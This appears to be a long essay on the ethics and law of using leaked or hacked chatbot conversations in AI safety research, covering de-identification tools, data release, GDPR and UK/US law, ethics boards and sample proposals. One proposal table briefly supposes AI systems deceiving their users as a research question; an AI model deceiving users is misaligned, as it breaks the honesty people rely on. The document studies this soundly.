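Removal software looks for names, addresses and similar details and replaces them with labels, but it misses many. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) tested several tools on legal cases. Microsoft's free tool, Presidio, missed at least one name in 71.3% of the cases, OpenAI's Privacy Filter in 66.6%, and another OpenAI tool, GABRIEL, running on GPT-5.4, in 22.8%. In the tutoring transcripts studied in *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026), Presidio left 159 names in place.

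Some tools for finding personal details in text are worst at finding the ones that could hurt people most. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested five tools on 1,000 artificial texts in 25 languages. Presidio found 7% of the most sensitive details, such as those about health and religion. The best tool, the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 77%.

Small miss rates also add up over a long chat history. Suppose a tool misses one detail in 20 and a user's chats contain 40. If the misses are independent, the chance of catching all 40 is only about 13%.

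0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13

A second check helps. For ShareChat, Yan and colleagues had another AI model look for personal details that the first pass had missed. But even a perfect tool would leave in details like the vet's horse and choir. To measure the remaining risk, Wen and Li altered 143 of their artificial interviews and counted how often 12 versions of AI models still named the right person. They chose interviews in which at least one version had already identified the person, so the identification rate before the changes is high.

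| Change to the interview | Average share of people still named |
|---|---|
| None | 75.1% |
| Mask names with Presidio | 62.0% |
| Mask names, then paraphrase | 45.9% |
| Remove passages that a specially trained model marks as identifying | 35.1% |
| Replace identifying facts with false ones | 34.2% |

Replacing real details with false ones gave the most protection, but it is a poor choice for safety research. If the software changes a user's age or medicine, a safe answer may look dangerous.

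### Analysing and reporting

Researchers who ask ChatGPT or Claude to label leaked chats send the text to another company. They can avoid this by running a downloadable model on their own computers. The best downloadable models are somewhat weaker, so people may have to read more of the chats to check the labels, which also intrudes on the users' privacy.

Reporting only totals protects people well when the groups are large, but a small change between two tables can still expose someone. If researchers report in a draft that 12 users discussed suicide, then report 11 in the final version because one person opted out, anyone who knows who opted out can tell that this person discussed suicide. Researchers can prevent this by finalizing the sample before they publish any counts, and by rounding or merging small ones.

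Quotations are riskier because, if the chat is still on the web, a reader can search for an exact sentence and find the rest. Paraphrasing defeats a simple search, but the table above shows how much identifying information it leaves, and Pham and colleagues found that rewriting messages barely reduced their matches. A paraphrase can also change the evidence, since one softened word may make a reckless answer look reasonable. Where possible, researchers should reproduce the failure with an invented prompt and quote the result.

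The last step is to delete the conversations, which is difficult because fragments survive in backups, email attachments and old versions of files. A team should list each copy when it makes it, though it can't delete copies it has sent to someone else.

### Four broken rules

Chen is unusually frank about how such rules fail in practice. The paper is about routers, which send each request to either a cheap or an expensive AI model. Companies often log the router's choice even when they don't log the text. Chen used 1.7 million requests from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M to test whether the choice reveals what a person asked about, and found that it sometimes does.

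Chen's rules required the conversations to stay on one remote machine and local models to do the analysis. The paper lists four departures from these rules. To estimate how long a study would take, Chen downloaded two WildChat files, including message text, to a personal computer and deleted them about nine minutes later. Across several studies, Chen displayed 1,060 short extracts in the window of Claude, an AI coding assistant, which sent them to Anthropic. Chen also copied tables containing coded internet addresses to the personal computer for about an hour, and saved a file of conversation codes in the project's version history, which then had to be rewritten.

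This probably hurt no one, because the chats came from datasets already available to researchers. If they had been hacked companion chats, the extracts would have been a serious breach, and might even have gone to the company whose chatbot the team was investigating. All four departures seem to have been made for convenience. The problem was the coding assistant, not the analysis models, which the rules covered carefully. A team handling stolen chats should therefore block the machine's internet access, so that nobody has to remember the rule.

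No ethics board reviewed Chen's study. Few papers publish a list like this one, but that doesn't show that other teams kept all their rules.

### Three ways to release the results

Protecting privacy is harder because other people need to be able to check the findings. If a team reports dangerous answers but shows none of them, readers have to trust the team, just as they have to trust AI companies that publish figures about their own chats.

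| Policy | What others can check | Main danger | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the conversations | Everything | Anyone can search them for a person, now or with better tools later | WildChat |
| Share them under contract | Everything, if they accept the terms | A recipient breaks or misreads the terms | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
| Publish only codes and statistics | The calculations, but not whether the team read the chats correctly | Mistakes or inventions go unnoticed | Mollaeefar and colleagues |

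Publishing leaked chats is hard to justify, since publishing conversations can be risky even with consent. For *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025), researchers considered sharing conversations whose participants had agreed to it. They could easily replace an address with a label, but could not do the same as easily with a career history. One example describes a promotion in 2018, a popular online course in 2020 and a move to industry in 2023.

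Contracts protect people better. Thomas and colleagues recommend sharing data of illicit origin only with verified researchers who accept a written policy. *DeEscalWild* (2026), a dataset made from public videos of police encounters, shows what such a policy can contain. It includes only transcripts with identifying details removed, and it has a restricted licence and a process for takedowns and corrections. But contracts can be vague. The LMSYS-Chat-1M licence forbids inferring sensitive personal data, and Chen couldn't tell whether this covers sorting messages by topic. Chen asked the licensor in October 2026, after doing the analysis.

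A team can also let others check its work without giving them the data. Wen and Li are designing a service that would let other researchers run tests on their artificial interviews without receiving a copy. For leaked chats, an outside reviewer could use the team's computer to relabel a random sample, then publish how often their labels match the team's. The team could then delete the text. The review wouldn't satisfy a company determined to dispute the result, but it would catch most honest mistakes if the team also reproduced the failures with invented prompts.

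For hacked chats, researchers should normally publish statistics with an outside check. Sharing the chats under contract makes sense when the finding is serious and disputed, for instance if a regulator needs to see the evidence. Even then, the team should publish counts rather than a row of codes for each chat, because the rows can be used to identify people.

### Finding someone in danger

A team that reads thousands of private chats is likely to come across someone in danger, so it needs a plan before it starts reading. One named person should make the decisions and have a clinician and a lawyer to call.

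Most leaked messages are probably weeks or months old by the time researchers read them, so a suicide plan will often describe a crisis that has already passed. Software can find recent plans if it sorts the messages by date and risk before anyone starts reading. If a plan concerns the coming days, the team should alert the chatbot company, which can usually tell whose account it is, or the emergency services if the chat gives a name or address. This breaks the rule against identifying users, but that rule exists to protect them. The clinician should help judge whether the message is role-play, since a police visit can frighten or endanger someone who was writing fiction.

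Confessions of crimes need a different approach. Thomas and colleagues warn that in some countries, including Britain, it may be an offence not to report terrorist activity discovered during research. Where the law leaves researchers a choice, the best guide is whether someone is still at risk. They should seek help for a child who is being beaten, but can leave a confession to an old theft unreported. If they reported every offence, their safety study would become a search of people's private messages without a warrant.

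Researchers have almost no discretion over images of child abuse, because possessing them is a crime in many countries, generally with no exception for research. Anyone who finds one should stop, make no copies, and contact the institution's lawyer and the police. A team can avoid most of this risk by never downloading images. Text can also be abusive, and Chen excluded every conversation that software had flagged for sexual content involving minors and kept only a count of them.

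Reporting may itself endanger a dissident. Thomas and colleagues mention the Philippines, where killers were targeting suspected drug users and dealers in 2016, and careless use of data from a drug market could have led to deaths. A team that finds a government's critic in a leak should delete the chat from its own copy and leave the country out of the paper. If the file is still online, the team should ask the host to remove it. Any warning to the person should go through an organisation that knows how to reach dissidents safely.

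### Telling the company and the victims

Researchers who find an open database should tell the company immediately and publish only after it has closed the leak. If they find that a chatbot gives dangerous answers, they should report that too, with a deadline, so that the company can't delay publication forever.

Companies don't always act when researchers contact them. Li wrote to Anthropic within a day of the interviews' release and asked it to withdraw them and seek consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of raw transcripts, and called its removal of details "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". By 8 January 2026 it had clarified the dataset's description but done nothing more. Chen notified the makers of three routers six days before submitting the paper, and only one had replied by the day before submission.

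The company should usually also be the one to tell the victims, because it has their addresses. If it refuses, researchers can go to the data protection authority or to Have I Been Pwned. Researchers should write to victims directly only as a last resort, for people in immediate danger, because the message could reach someone the victim lives with.

### The researchers who read the chats

Reading one account of abuse after another can harm the reader. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American content moderators who said their work had traumatised them. Researchers usually read text instead of watching videos, and they see far less material, but they may be students who find it hard to refuse a supervisor. Researchers should be able to decline this work without giving a reason, read for only a few hours at a time and see a counsellor who doesn't report to the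 team.

The simplest protection is to read fewer messages. In Chen's study, nobody read any message from the groups flagged for sex, self-harm, harassment or violence, so Chen couldn't check whether the flags were right. That would be unacceptable in a study of how a chatbot answers suicidal users. A random sample is a reasonable compromise, since reading 400 of 10,000 flagged messages is enough to estimate the error rate to within about five percentage points.

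Some people in the data may pose a danger to researchers. Waldek and colleagues warn that trying to identify a pseudonymous user can seriously harm both the researcher and the user, especially when the user is a violent extremist. A user who learns that a named academic has read their sexual fantasies may also be angry, with some reason. The university should give the public a complaints address that doesn't go directly to a student.

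## What do the law and ethics boards require?

A team can protect the people in leaked chats and still break the law, because some rules depend on how the team got the file. The European Union restricts what researchers may do with personal data, the United Kingdom adds criminal offences, and the United States mainly punishes people who enter computers without permission. No court seems to have ruled on a safety study of leaked chats. Marcello Ienca says in ETH News' *We have to ask ourselves what to do with hacked data* that he knows of no scientist who has been charged for downloading hacked data. Researchers therefore have to reason from statutes and cases about other kinds of data.

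| Step | European Union | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining | Crime to get past a security measure | Crime to access data without authority, or to obtain personal data without the company's consent | Crime to enter a computer without authorisation |
| Holding | Needs a legal basis | Needs a legal basis, and can be a crime without the company's consent | No general federal privacy law |
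| Analysing | Stricter rule for sensitive data, and a duty to inform people | Much the same, plus an offence of re-identification | Federal research rule, with an exemption for public information |
| Publishing | Identifying details rarely allowed | Disclosure without the company's consent can be a crime | Strong protection for free speech |

### Obtaining the chats

Breaking into a chatbot company's computers is a crime in all three places, but the law is less clear about a database the company left open. A 2013 EU directive requires member states to punish people who deliberately get past a security measure, so it may not cover access to an unprotected database. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers any access a person knows is unauthorised. Thomas and colleagues point out that laws of this kind can apply even if there was no technical barrier.

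The American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes access "without authorization". In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court compared the test to a gate that is either up or down. This comparison doesn't settle a case like Chat & Ask AI, whose faulty settings let anyone become an "authenticated" user. A prosecutor could argue that the sign-in step was a gate, and a defence lawyer could reply that the gate was open. The appeals court in the AT&T email case might have answered the question, but it decided the case on other grounds.

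In 2024, a German court fined a programmer €3,000 for opening a customer database with a password he had found in a company's software, even though he had exposed a serious leak. But American prosecutors have had instructions since 2022 not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy protects someone who tests or fixes a security flaw, but probably not someone who copies an exposed database to study how a chatbot behaves.

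Collecting indexed share links carries less criminal risk. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), a federal appeals court held that collecting web pages open to everyone probably doesn't violate the computer-misuse law. But later that year, the trial court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. A researcher who scrapes shared chats may likewise be sued without having committed a crime, especially if they have an account and have accepted terms that forbid automated copying. European copyright law lets research organisations copy works for automated analysis, but only if they have lawful access to them. That condition is easy to meet for an open web page but very hard for a hacked file.

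### Holding a file that somebody else stole

Ienca is more confident that scientists may legally analyse public hacked data than that they may download it, because some countries could treat the copy as stolen property. Germany's offence of handling stolen data applies only if the data is not publicly accessible and the person wants to make money or harm somebody.

British law is much broader. Section 170 of the *Data Protection Act 2018* makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly obtain or disclose personal data without the consent of the controller, the organisation that decides how the data is used. Keeping the data without the original controller's consent is also an offence. For a leaked chat, the controller is normally the chatbot company, so consent from the person who wrote the chat would not be enough, and a company that researchers suspect of hiding a danger could refuse its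 consent.

The Act provides several defences. Researchers can try to prove that the public interest justified what they did. They can also show that they reasonably believed this and were working towards an academic publication. A focused study of a serious danger would have a decent chance with either defence, but a team that downloads hacked data before it has a research question would struggle with both. The maximum penalty is a fine.

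### A legal basis under the GDPR

The EU's main privacy law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). The UK has kept a similar version since leaving the EU. The GDPR applies to information about anyone who can be identified, so it usually still covers a long chat after the names are removed.

Anyone who uses personal data needs one of the legal bases that the GDPR lists. Consent is rarely available for leaked chats, which leaves two main options. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, explained both in its April 2026 draft, *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes*.

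The first option is a task in the public interest. EU or national law must assign that task to the researcher's organisation, so a study doesn't qualify just by being useful. Laws on higher education often assign such a task to universities. A private safety group can use this basis only if a similar law covers the group.

Most private groups would need the second option, a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the interests of the people in the data. The EDPB gives genuine research considerable weight. Against this, a team must weigh what people reasonably expected and any risk that remains after its precautions. Only precautions beyond the legal minimum count in the team's favor. Users of a companion app don't expect researchers to read their chats, so a team would need an important research question and very strong protections.

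The GDPR also treats research as compatible with the original purpose of data collection. A chatbot company could rely on this rule to study its own logs, often under its original legal basis. Researchers with a hacked file would have to establish their own lawful basis, because the thief had none.

These advantages apply only to real scientific research. The EDPB looks for a methodical plan, ethical standards, results that others can check, independent and qualified researchers, an aim of adding to public knowledge, and a realistic chance of doing so. An independent safety group can meet all six criteria, unlike someone browsing a leak for shocking examples.

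The definition of scientific research may soon change. *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (Wyber, 2026) explains that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to define the term in the GDPR for the first time. EU governments agreed on their position in October 2026, and *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White) reports that they want to keep the existing definition of personal data. Science Europe's *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus*, published in late November before negotiations on the final text, argues that the definition of research should depend on a study's methods and not on its expected contribution to innovation. A definition that required such a contribution could exclude safety research that shows only that a product is dangerous.

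### The stricter rule for sensitive data

The GDPR bans the use of data about health, sex life, sexual orientation, religion and political opinions unless an exception applies. The ban also covers data that reveals such facts indirectly, such as a question about drinking before a blood test. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that if someone collects data in bulk and can't separate the items, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban. This would apply to almost any large chat leak.

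One exception covers sensitive data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves. The EDPB says a person must have intended, by a clear action, to show the information to the general public. Researchers should check which settings the service offered and whether users understood them. Grok's users saw no warning, so their chats almost certainly don't qualify. ChatGPT's users ticked a box, but its label was confusing, so the exception is unsafe to rely on. Even if a user published a chat on purpose, the exception doesn't cover other people's information in it.

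Researchers will therefore usually need an exception in national law, and the exceptions differ between countries. Germany allows research on sensitive data without consent if the study needs the data and the researchers' interest in using it substantially outweighs the interests of the people it describes. British law requires the research to be in the public interest and unlikely to cause anyone substantial damage or distress. A team with members in several countries has to check each country's law.

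Under a separate rule, researchers can use information about crimes only with official supervision or if a specific law allows it. This rule could easily cover the Muah.AI prompts that asked for sexual images of children, because they were linked to email addresses.

### The duty to inform people

Researchers who get personal data from a source other than the person it describes must tell that person what they are doing with it. PANELFIT's *Right to Information*, a guide to the GDPR, gives a deadline of one month after they obtain the data. Researchers are exempt if informing people is impossible, would take disproportionate effort, or would seriously impair the study.

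The EDPB wants researchers to use these exceptions sparingly. It accepts that contacting people may take disproportionate effort if there are very many of them, if their contact details are hard to find, or if the data is more than about ten years old. A team that doesn't write to people individually should still publish a notice, for instance on a website.

For anonymous share links, a team can easily show that it has no way to reach the users. If a hacked file contains email addresses, the team has a weaker case for not notifying users, because emailing them takes little effort. An email could reveal to a partner that someone used an AI girlfriend site, but the GDPR has no exception for notices that would put their recipients at risk. A team could argue that this danger makes the effort of notifying users disproportionate, but it should ask the regulator before relying on this.

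### A survey that relied on stolen addresses

Svetlana Abramova and Rainer Böhme of the University of Innsbruck worked through these rules for *Anatomy of a High-Profile Data Breach*. The breach exposed the data of about 272,000 customers of Ledger, a French maker of cryptocurrency wallets. The researchers downloaded the leaked file in December 2020, a day after it appeared on a hacking forum.

The researchers chose the public interest as their legal basis for using the customers' email addresses, and cited the freedom of research in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. They argued that they had no other way to contact many cryptocurrency owners who had been through a breach at a security company. They relied on consent for the survey answers. The university's data protection officer and ethics board both approved the plan.

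The argument shows why the researchers needed the addresses, but under the EDPB's later guidelines they would also have to name the law that gives their university its research task. A public university can probably do that, but a private safety group making the same argument might have no such law.

From November 2021 the researchers sent 31,632 invitations and received 104 usable responses. Six people asked them to erase their address and eleven objected to its use. Others phoned the university or wrote to its staff to ask whether the email was genuine, and the researchers admit they had not foreseen this burden. They had held the addresses for more than ten months before sending the first invitation, and they never wrote to about 240,000 customers. They presumably relied on one of the exceptions to the duty to inform.

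Abramova and Böhme told Ledger about the study before the survey began, but chose not to work with the company in order to remain independent. In Britain, downloading the customer list without Ledger's consent could have been an offence, and they would have needed one of the legal defences. A study of chats would be harder to justify in any European country, because chats can contain sensitive data, for which the GDPR has a stricter rule. That rule did not apply to the Ledger study, since an email address on a customer list is not sensitive data.

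### Publishing and re-identification

The EDPB considers it appropriate to publish directly identifying details only in certain cases, such as when the research is about politicians or the person consents. American law gives publishers more freedom. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court protected a radio host who had broadcast an illegally recorded phone call, because he had no part in the recording and the call concerned a public issue. A chatbot's dangerous advice is also a public issue, but private matters such as a user's affair are not, so the case gives little support to someone who publishes a whole file of private chats.

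In Britain, readers of a published dataset can also commit a crime by identifying the people in it. Section 171, *Re-identification of de-identified personal data* (2018), forbids anyone to knowingly or recklessly re-identify data without the consent of the controller that de-identified it. When the government introduced the offence, The Register's *UK Data Protection Bill lands* (2017) reported that the bill had no specific exemption for security researchers. The final *Data Protection Act 2018* exempts people who test how well the de-identification works, provided they intend no harm, reasonably believe the test is in the public interest, and notify the regulator or the controller, within 72 hours if feasible. Li would have met that deadline, having written to Anthropic within a day of the interviews' release.

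If a research team removes the names from a hacked file and shares the result, anyone in Britain who then identifies a user may be committing a crime. The offence doesn't protect people in the raw file, because nobody has de-identified it.

A team may also want to share a model it has trained on leaked chats, such as one that detects messages about suicide. Mondaq's *Unwrapping the EDPB's guidance on AI models and data protection* explains that organisations using another developer's model are expected to check whether that developer used personal data lawfully. Other organisations could therefore find it difficult to adopt a safety tool trained on stolen data.

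### Material that is illegal to hold

English law allows a defence of "legitimate reason" for possessing images of child abuse. In a 2000 case about a university lecturer, the High Court said this defence should succeed only for a genuine researcher with no alternative. A team studying chatbot conversations would hardly ever qualify.

Possessing text is usually legal, but there are exceptions. Since 2015, it has been an offence in England to possess written advice on sexually abusing children, unless the holder has a legitimate reason. British terrorism law also forbids collecting information useful to terrorists, though academic research can be a reasonable excuse. A safety team that searches a leak for successful jailbreaks might collect such material, so it should take legal advice before searching.

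### Why ethics boards often leave public data alone

American ethics boards work under the Common Rule, a federal regulation for research that the government conducts or funds, though many universities apply it more widely. It protects people whose identifiable private information a researcher uses, including information they gave for one purpose and reasonably expected to stay private. A conversation with a companion app fits that description well.

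The rule exempts studies of identifiable private information that is "publicly available", but it doesn't define the phrase. A board could apply the exemption to anything on the internet, including a hacker's upload, or only to material that somebody lawfully made public. A second exemption covers researchers who record nothing that readily identifies people, never contact them and don't try to identify them. Both exemptions can apply to children's data.

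If neither exemption fits, researchers need consent or a waiver. To grant a waiver, a board must find that:

- the study poses no more than minimal risk, roughly the risk of everyday life
- it could not practicably go ahead without the waiver
- it could not practicably use data without identifying details, if it uses identifiable data
- the waiver will not harm people's rights or welfare
- people will get relevant information afterwards, where appropriate.

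Hacked companion chats could easily fail the first condition, so one board might refuse a study a waiver. Another might exempt the same study from all five conditions because the file is "publicly available". That exemption is hard to defend, since people shouldn't get less protection because a thief uploaded their chats. In Europe, researchers with a waiver would still need a legal basis for using the data, which the EDPB treats as separate from ethical consent to take part in research.

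Security researchers have argued for years that even public data can need ethics review. Thomas and colleagues cite a panel of experts who argued in 2012 that public files can still identify people, and they add that researchers are biased judges of their own projects. They understand why some researchers avoid ethics boards, since a committee set up for medical trials may take months and know little about computers. Their own board at Cambridge has computing specialists and aims to answer simple cases within five working days.

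Ienca wants ethics committees to review every study that uses hacked data. According to Thomas and colleagues, approval may also help researchers show that they had no criminal intent, and may lead the university to share the legal risk.

### How often AI researchers ask

The best available figures on how much AI research goes through ethics approval come from people who run ethics boards. *Large Language Models and the Disappearing Private Sphere* (Cappello, Dada and colleagues, 2024) surveyed board chairs and ethics staff at Canadian public universities in late 2023 and received 40 usable answers. Fifteen people guessed that less than 20% of AI research at their university went through ethics approval, only one guessed more than 80%, and eight did not know.

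These are guesses, and much AI research involves no personal data and needs no approval. But the respondents thought the main reason was that researchers didn't know the requirements, and 34 of the 40 wanted clearer national guidance on AI. Cappello and colleagues describe a project at their own university that collected health information from children without review until somebody complained anonymously. Together with the tiny share of language-processing papers that report approval, this suggests that many AI researchers don't think of using a chat dataset as research on people.

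### Conference and professional rules

Conferences review far more AI research than ethics boards do, though only after the researchers have used the data. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, has had a code of ethics since 2023. Under the code, researchers who create a dataset about real people should get those people's explicit consent or explain why they could not. They should also avoid datasets that the creators have withdrawn, or justify using them. The code therefore doesn't ban leaked chats, since researchers could comply by giving a good explanation.

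USENIX Security has required papers to discuss ethics since 2025. It is stricter in practice, because its reviewers can reject a paper on ethical grounds even if an ethics board approved the study. The third version of the Association of Internet Researchers' guidelines, issued in 2019, sets out questions for each stage of a project, from designing it to deleting the data. It suggests that researchers who could not get consent from everyone should still ask the people they want to quote. With leaked chats, researchers would often have to identify those people before they could ask them.

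### Safety groups without an ethics board

Many independent safety groups have no ethics board, and the Common Rule doesn't bind them if they take no federal money. They can work with a university, or pay a commercial board to review a study, which is common in American medical research. In one of the EDPB's examples, an AI start-up studies bias with a university and submits the project to the university's board. This also helps the start-up show that its work counts as scientific research under the GDPR.

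A group that can do neither could appoint its own panel, with a privacy lawyer, a clinician and someone who represents chatbot users, and publish the panel's advice. The panel would be less independent than a board, but it should at least have the power to stop the study. It should meet before anyone downloads the file, because the British offence and the GDPR's duties can apply as soon as the group has a copy.

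## Which studies of leaked conversations would pass an ethical test?

A board or panel needs a standard for judging a study before anyone downloads a leaked file. The most useful one comes from *Is it ethical to use hacked data in scientific research?* by Ienca and Vayena (2021), who regard research on hacked data as ethically problematic but would allow exceptions under six criteria. An Australian team has used these criteria to win approval for a study of two hacked far-right sites. With some adjustment, the criteria also work for exposed chats, and they rule out some tempting studies. But they give reviewers little help when the criteria conflict.

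### The six criteria

The Register and an interview with Ienca in ETH News explain what each criterion requires. All six leave something for the board to decide.

| Criterion | What researchers must show | What the board still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit against risk | The study has high social value, and its benefits clearly outweigh its possible harms | How much benefit is enough |
| Uniqueness | Conventional methods could not have produced the data | Whether a slower or poorer substitute counts |
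| Consent | Identifiable people have agreed or, if that is impossible, the risk is minimal and the benefit obvious | What "minimal" means for people a hacker has already exposed |
| Traceability | They have recorded how and where they got the data | How much of that record to publish |
| Privacy | They have anonymised the data, even if the hacker published names | What to do with text that nobody can make anonymous |
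| Approval | An ethics board has judged the study by the other five criteria | Whether to review a study that the rules exempt |

Ienca says being open about the source should also keep other scientists from feeling they have to steal data. It isn't obvious how a published record would do that, though it could expose a researcher who had paid a thief. He wants a committee to apply the other five criteria because researchers shouldn't judge their own projects. Few of the papers that Thomas and colleagues audited recorded a board's explicit approval.

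The consent criterion depends heavily on how a board measures risk. Suppose hackers have published a woman's chats about her eating disorder along with her email address. According to The Register, a study without her consent may go ahead only if the risk is minimal. A board that considers what would happen if the researchers' copy leaked would probably refuse. But Ienca told ETH News that a study must not put people at greater risk than the hack already has. A careful team could argue that its copy adds almost no risk because the chats are already online. Counting only the added risk makes sense because the researchers didn't cause the rest, but it also means that a worse leak makes a study easier to justify.

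It is also unclear whether a study has to meet every criterion. Ienca's wording in ETH News suggests that it does. EPFL's *Can responsible research be done with hacked data?*, a summary from Ienca's university, describes a less strict test. A formal review can make an exception if the benefits outweigh the risks, and researchers should preserve consent and privacy "wherever possible".

The strict reading works well for uniqueness, because researchers have no reason to use leaked chats if other data can answer the question, however valuable the answer. For privacy, it would rule out every study of long conversations, since none can remove the risk completely. A sensible board would therefore check uniqueness first, then weigh the remaining benefits and risks.

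Reviewers may disagree about whether a study of leaked conversations is ethical, even when they have all the facts. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* describes conference committees whose members could not agree on whether a paper was ethical. Such disagreements are especially hard to settle when some members judge a study by its consequences and others by whether it respects people's rights, and neither side has noticed this difference. Better evidence of the study's benefits may persuade the first group but not the second.

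Surveys cited in *Public, Identifiable, and Effectively Immutable* also found disagreement about the ethics of research with online data. Staff at 59 American ethics boards did not agree on which studies of online communities need review. Among 263 researchers who use online data, disagreements about ethics were unrelated to discipline, method or workplace, so a team can't easily predict what its reviewers will think.

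### How the data got out

In *Analyzing the Ethical Implications of Research Using Leaked Data* (2020), Boustead and Herr argued that researchers should first find out how the data became public. How it leaked affects how far they can trust it and whom the study could harm.

A leaker may release only the most damning material or alter it, and someone who passes it on may have other motives. Boustead and Herr give the example of Russian intelligence agencies that published stolen documents through WikiLeaks to hide their own political purpose. They treat bad data as an ethical problem as well as a scientific one, because a study that can't produce valid knowledge puts people at risk for nothing. If a leaker had a motive to alter the data, researchers should look for signs of tampering, for instance by comparing different copies of the same document.

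Research on leaks may also be unfair, because people who use badly secured services are more likely to end up in a leak and so bear more of the burden. Boustead and Herr want researchers to ask whether those people will benefit. They think it is probably wrong to study leaked data that covers only a disadvantaged group, or to use a leak against such a group, for example by training software to recognise LGBTQ people from their writing.

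They want boards to be "extraordinarily hesitant" to treat private, identifiable data as public just because it has leaked. Boards should also keep checking a study after they approve it, because leakers sometimes release files in stages, and a later file may identify people in an earlier one.

Boustead and Herr call their framework a tool, not a universal set of rules. It covers what researchers should investigate about a hack, but not how much more valuable a study must be when its data was stolen, or how much doubt about tampering is too much.

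### The Iron March and Gab study

Waldek and colleagues applied Ienca and Vayena's criteria to the hacked data from Iron March and Gab. They wanted to test whether three kinds of online behaviour show that an extremist is moving towards violence. The Iron March forum went offline in 2017, and its whole database, with more than 1,500 accounts, appeared online in 2019. The Gab data contains more than 40 million posts. The ethics committee at Victoria University in Melbourne, where most of the team worked, approved the study and waived consent.

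The team based its case for the study's benefit on the danger of far-right violence. In 2018, Robert Bowers used Gab to announce an attack before murdering eleven people at a Pittsburgh synagogue. Professionals use structured questionnaires to judge whether someone is likely to become violent, but researchers have done little to test how well they work. The team planned to compare its findings with three of these questionnaires. To limit the risk, it would look for patterns of language and behaviour rather than investigate individuals.

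The team argued that the data are unique because violent extremists are few, some are in prison, and their websites often vanish. Gab has tried to block automated collection since 2023, and the hacked file contains both private and public posts, so researchers can compare the two. Iron March is unusually revealing because its members wrote unguardedly. But extremists have since become more careful, which weakens the study, because the way they wrote before 2017 may be a poor guide to how dangerous people write now.

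The team's main argument for a consent waiver was that finding and contacting the users could hurt them. It could also endanger the researchers, some of whom are targets of the far right because of their identities. The team believed that re-identifying people, even to ask permission, would breach Australia's privacy law.

To protect privacy, the researchers promised to replace usernames with codes, avoid quotations, and redact or paraphrase any they couldn't avoid. They also said they would tell the police about a specific threat to public safety. They admitted that these precautions could not protect everyone, because others had already published some users' identities.

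The team had the most trouble with traceability. They recorded where they got the files and how distant they were from the thefts, but felt this was not enough, so they kept re-examining their reasons for studying extremists. That is worthwhile, but it overlaps with the other criteria and doesn't show whether a file is genuine. The team says traceability needs more research.

Before the team applied, the committee's chair advised it on concerns and precautions, and the committee later approved the study. Other teams should also seek the chair's advice before applying, since many committee members have never seen a proposal to use hacked data. But a chair who helped shape an application may find it harder to reject, so someone else should lead the review.

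Several of these arguments fail for ordinary chatbot users. They are much easier to recruit than violent extremists, and researchers can ask them to donate their chats. Waldek and colleagues could study language across millions of posts without paying much attention to any single one, but a safety researcher has to read individual conversations closely to judge whether an answer was dangerous. Many Gab users also wrote under pseudonyms for an audience, while people talk to a companion app alone, often from an account linked to their email address. And the team could override likely refusals because it opposed its subjects' aims, a reason that doesn't apply to ordinary chatbot users. The warning about contacting people and the precautions about quotations apply much better.

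### Four proposals

Suppose four teams bring proposals to the same board. The proposals are invented, but the fourth closely resembles a published study.

| | Hacked companion app | Open storage bucket | Archived share links | Posted transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety question | How does the app respond to suicidal users? | How often do models give harmful medical advice? | Does a chatbot agree with false claims more readily in long chats? | Do AI systems deceive their users? |
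| Benefit against risk | High benefit, very high risk | High benefit, high risk | Moderate benefit and risk | High benefit, low risk |
| Uniqueness | Strong for long relationships | Strong for rates in ordinary use | Strong only for long chats | Strong for variety, weak for proof that deception happens |
| Consent | None, and asking is dangerous | None | None, and some users have deleted their chats | Implied by the post, and easy to ask for |
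| Traceability | Poor | Good | Good | Good for share links, poor for screenshots |
| Privacy | Very hard to protect | Hard to protect | Manageable without quotations | Manageable |
| Approval | Full review | Full review | Full review, even if the rules exempt it | Short review |
| Verdict | No | No, if the team takes a copy | Yes, for long chats still online | Yes |
| What would change it | Outside evidence that the app is contributing to deaths | The company lets the team work on its computers | The company has disabled all old links | The posts came from a closed group |

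### The hacked companion app

The first team wants to download a database that hackers stole from a companion app. The team would find the conversations in which users mention suicide, then count how often the chatbot discouraged suicide, encouraged it or ignored the mention.

The benefit could be large if the app is still running, since its current users face the same danger. But the team could send the app invented messages to find out whether it ever encourages suicide. The team needs real logs only to learn how often this happens, and how the app responds to people who have confided in it for months. No public dataset covers such relationships well. The board should therefore make the team drop every question it could answer with a test account.

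The team can't safely email users to ask for consent, so the study would have to meet Ienca and Vayena's exception for studies with minimal risk and an obvious benefit. A file that connects suicidal thoughts to email addresses poses far more than minimal risk if the team loses control of it. The team can delete the addresses, but the conversations may still identify people.

The team also can't be sure the file is genuine. A thief who wanted to ruin the company could have added a few horrifying answers. If anyone tested the app before the breach and kept a record, the team could compare that record with the stolen copies of the test chats. This would catch careless or widespread tampering, but not a handful of lines added to other people's conversations.

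The board should refuse this proposal. The question is serious, but the team has no particular reason to suspect this app and would be searching people's worst moments to see what turns up. Evidence from outside the file could change the verdict. If coroners had linked two recent deaths to the app, for example, the benefit would be much clearer, and the team could search only for answers like those in the two cases.

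Even then, reasonable reviewers would disagree. One might approve the search because it could save the next user, while another might refuse because the conversations were stolen and contain things these users had told nobody else. Boustead and Herr recommend consulting members of vulnerable groups, which would help here. They also note the criticism that ethics boards can be paternalistic when they keep such groups out of research. People who have been suicidal may want this study to happen more than the board does.

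### The open storage bucket

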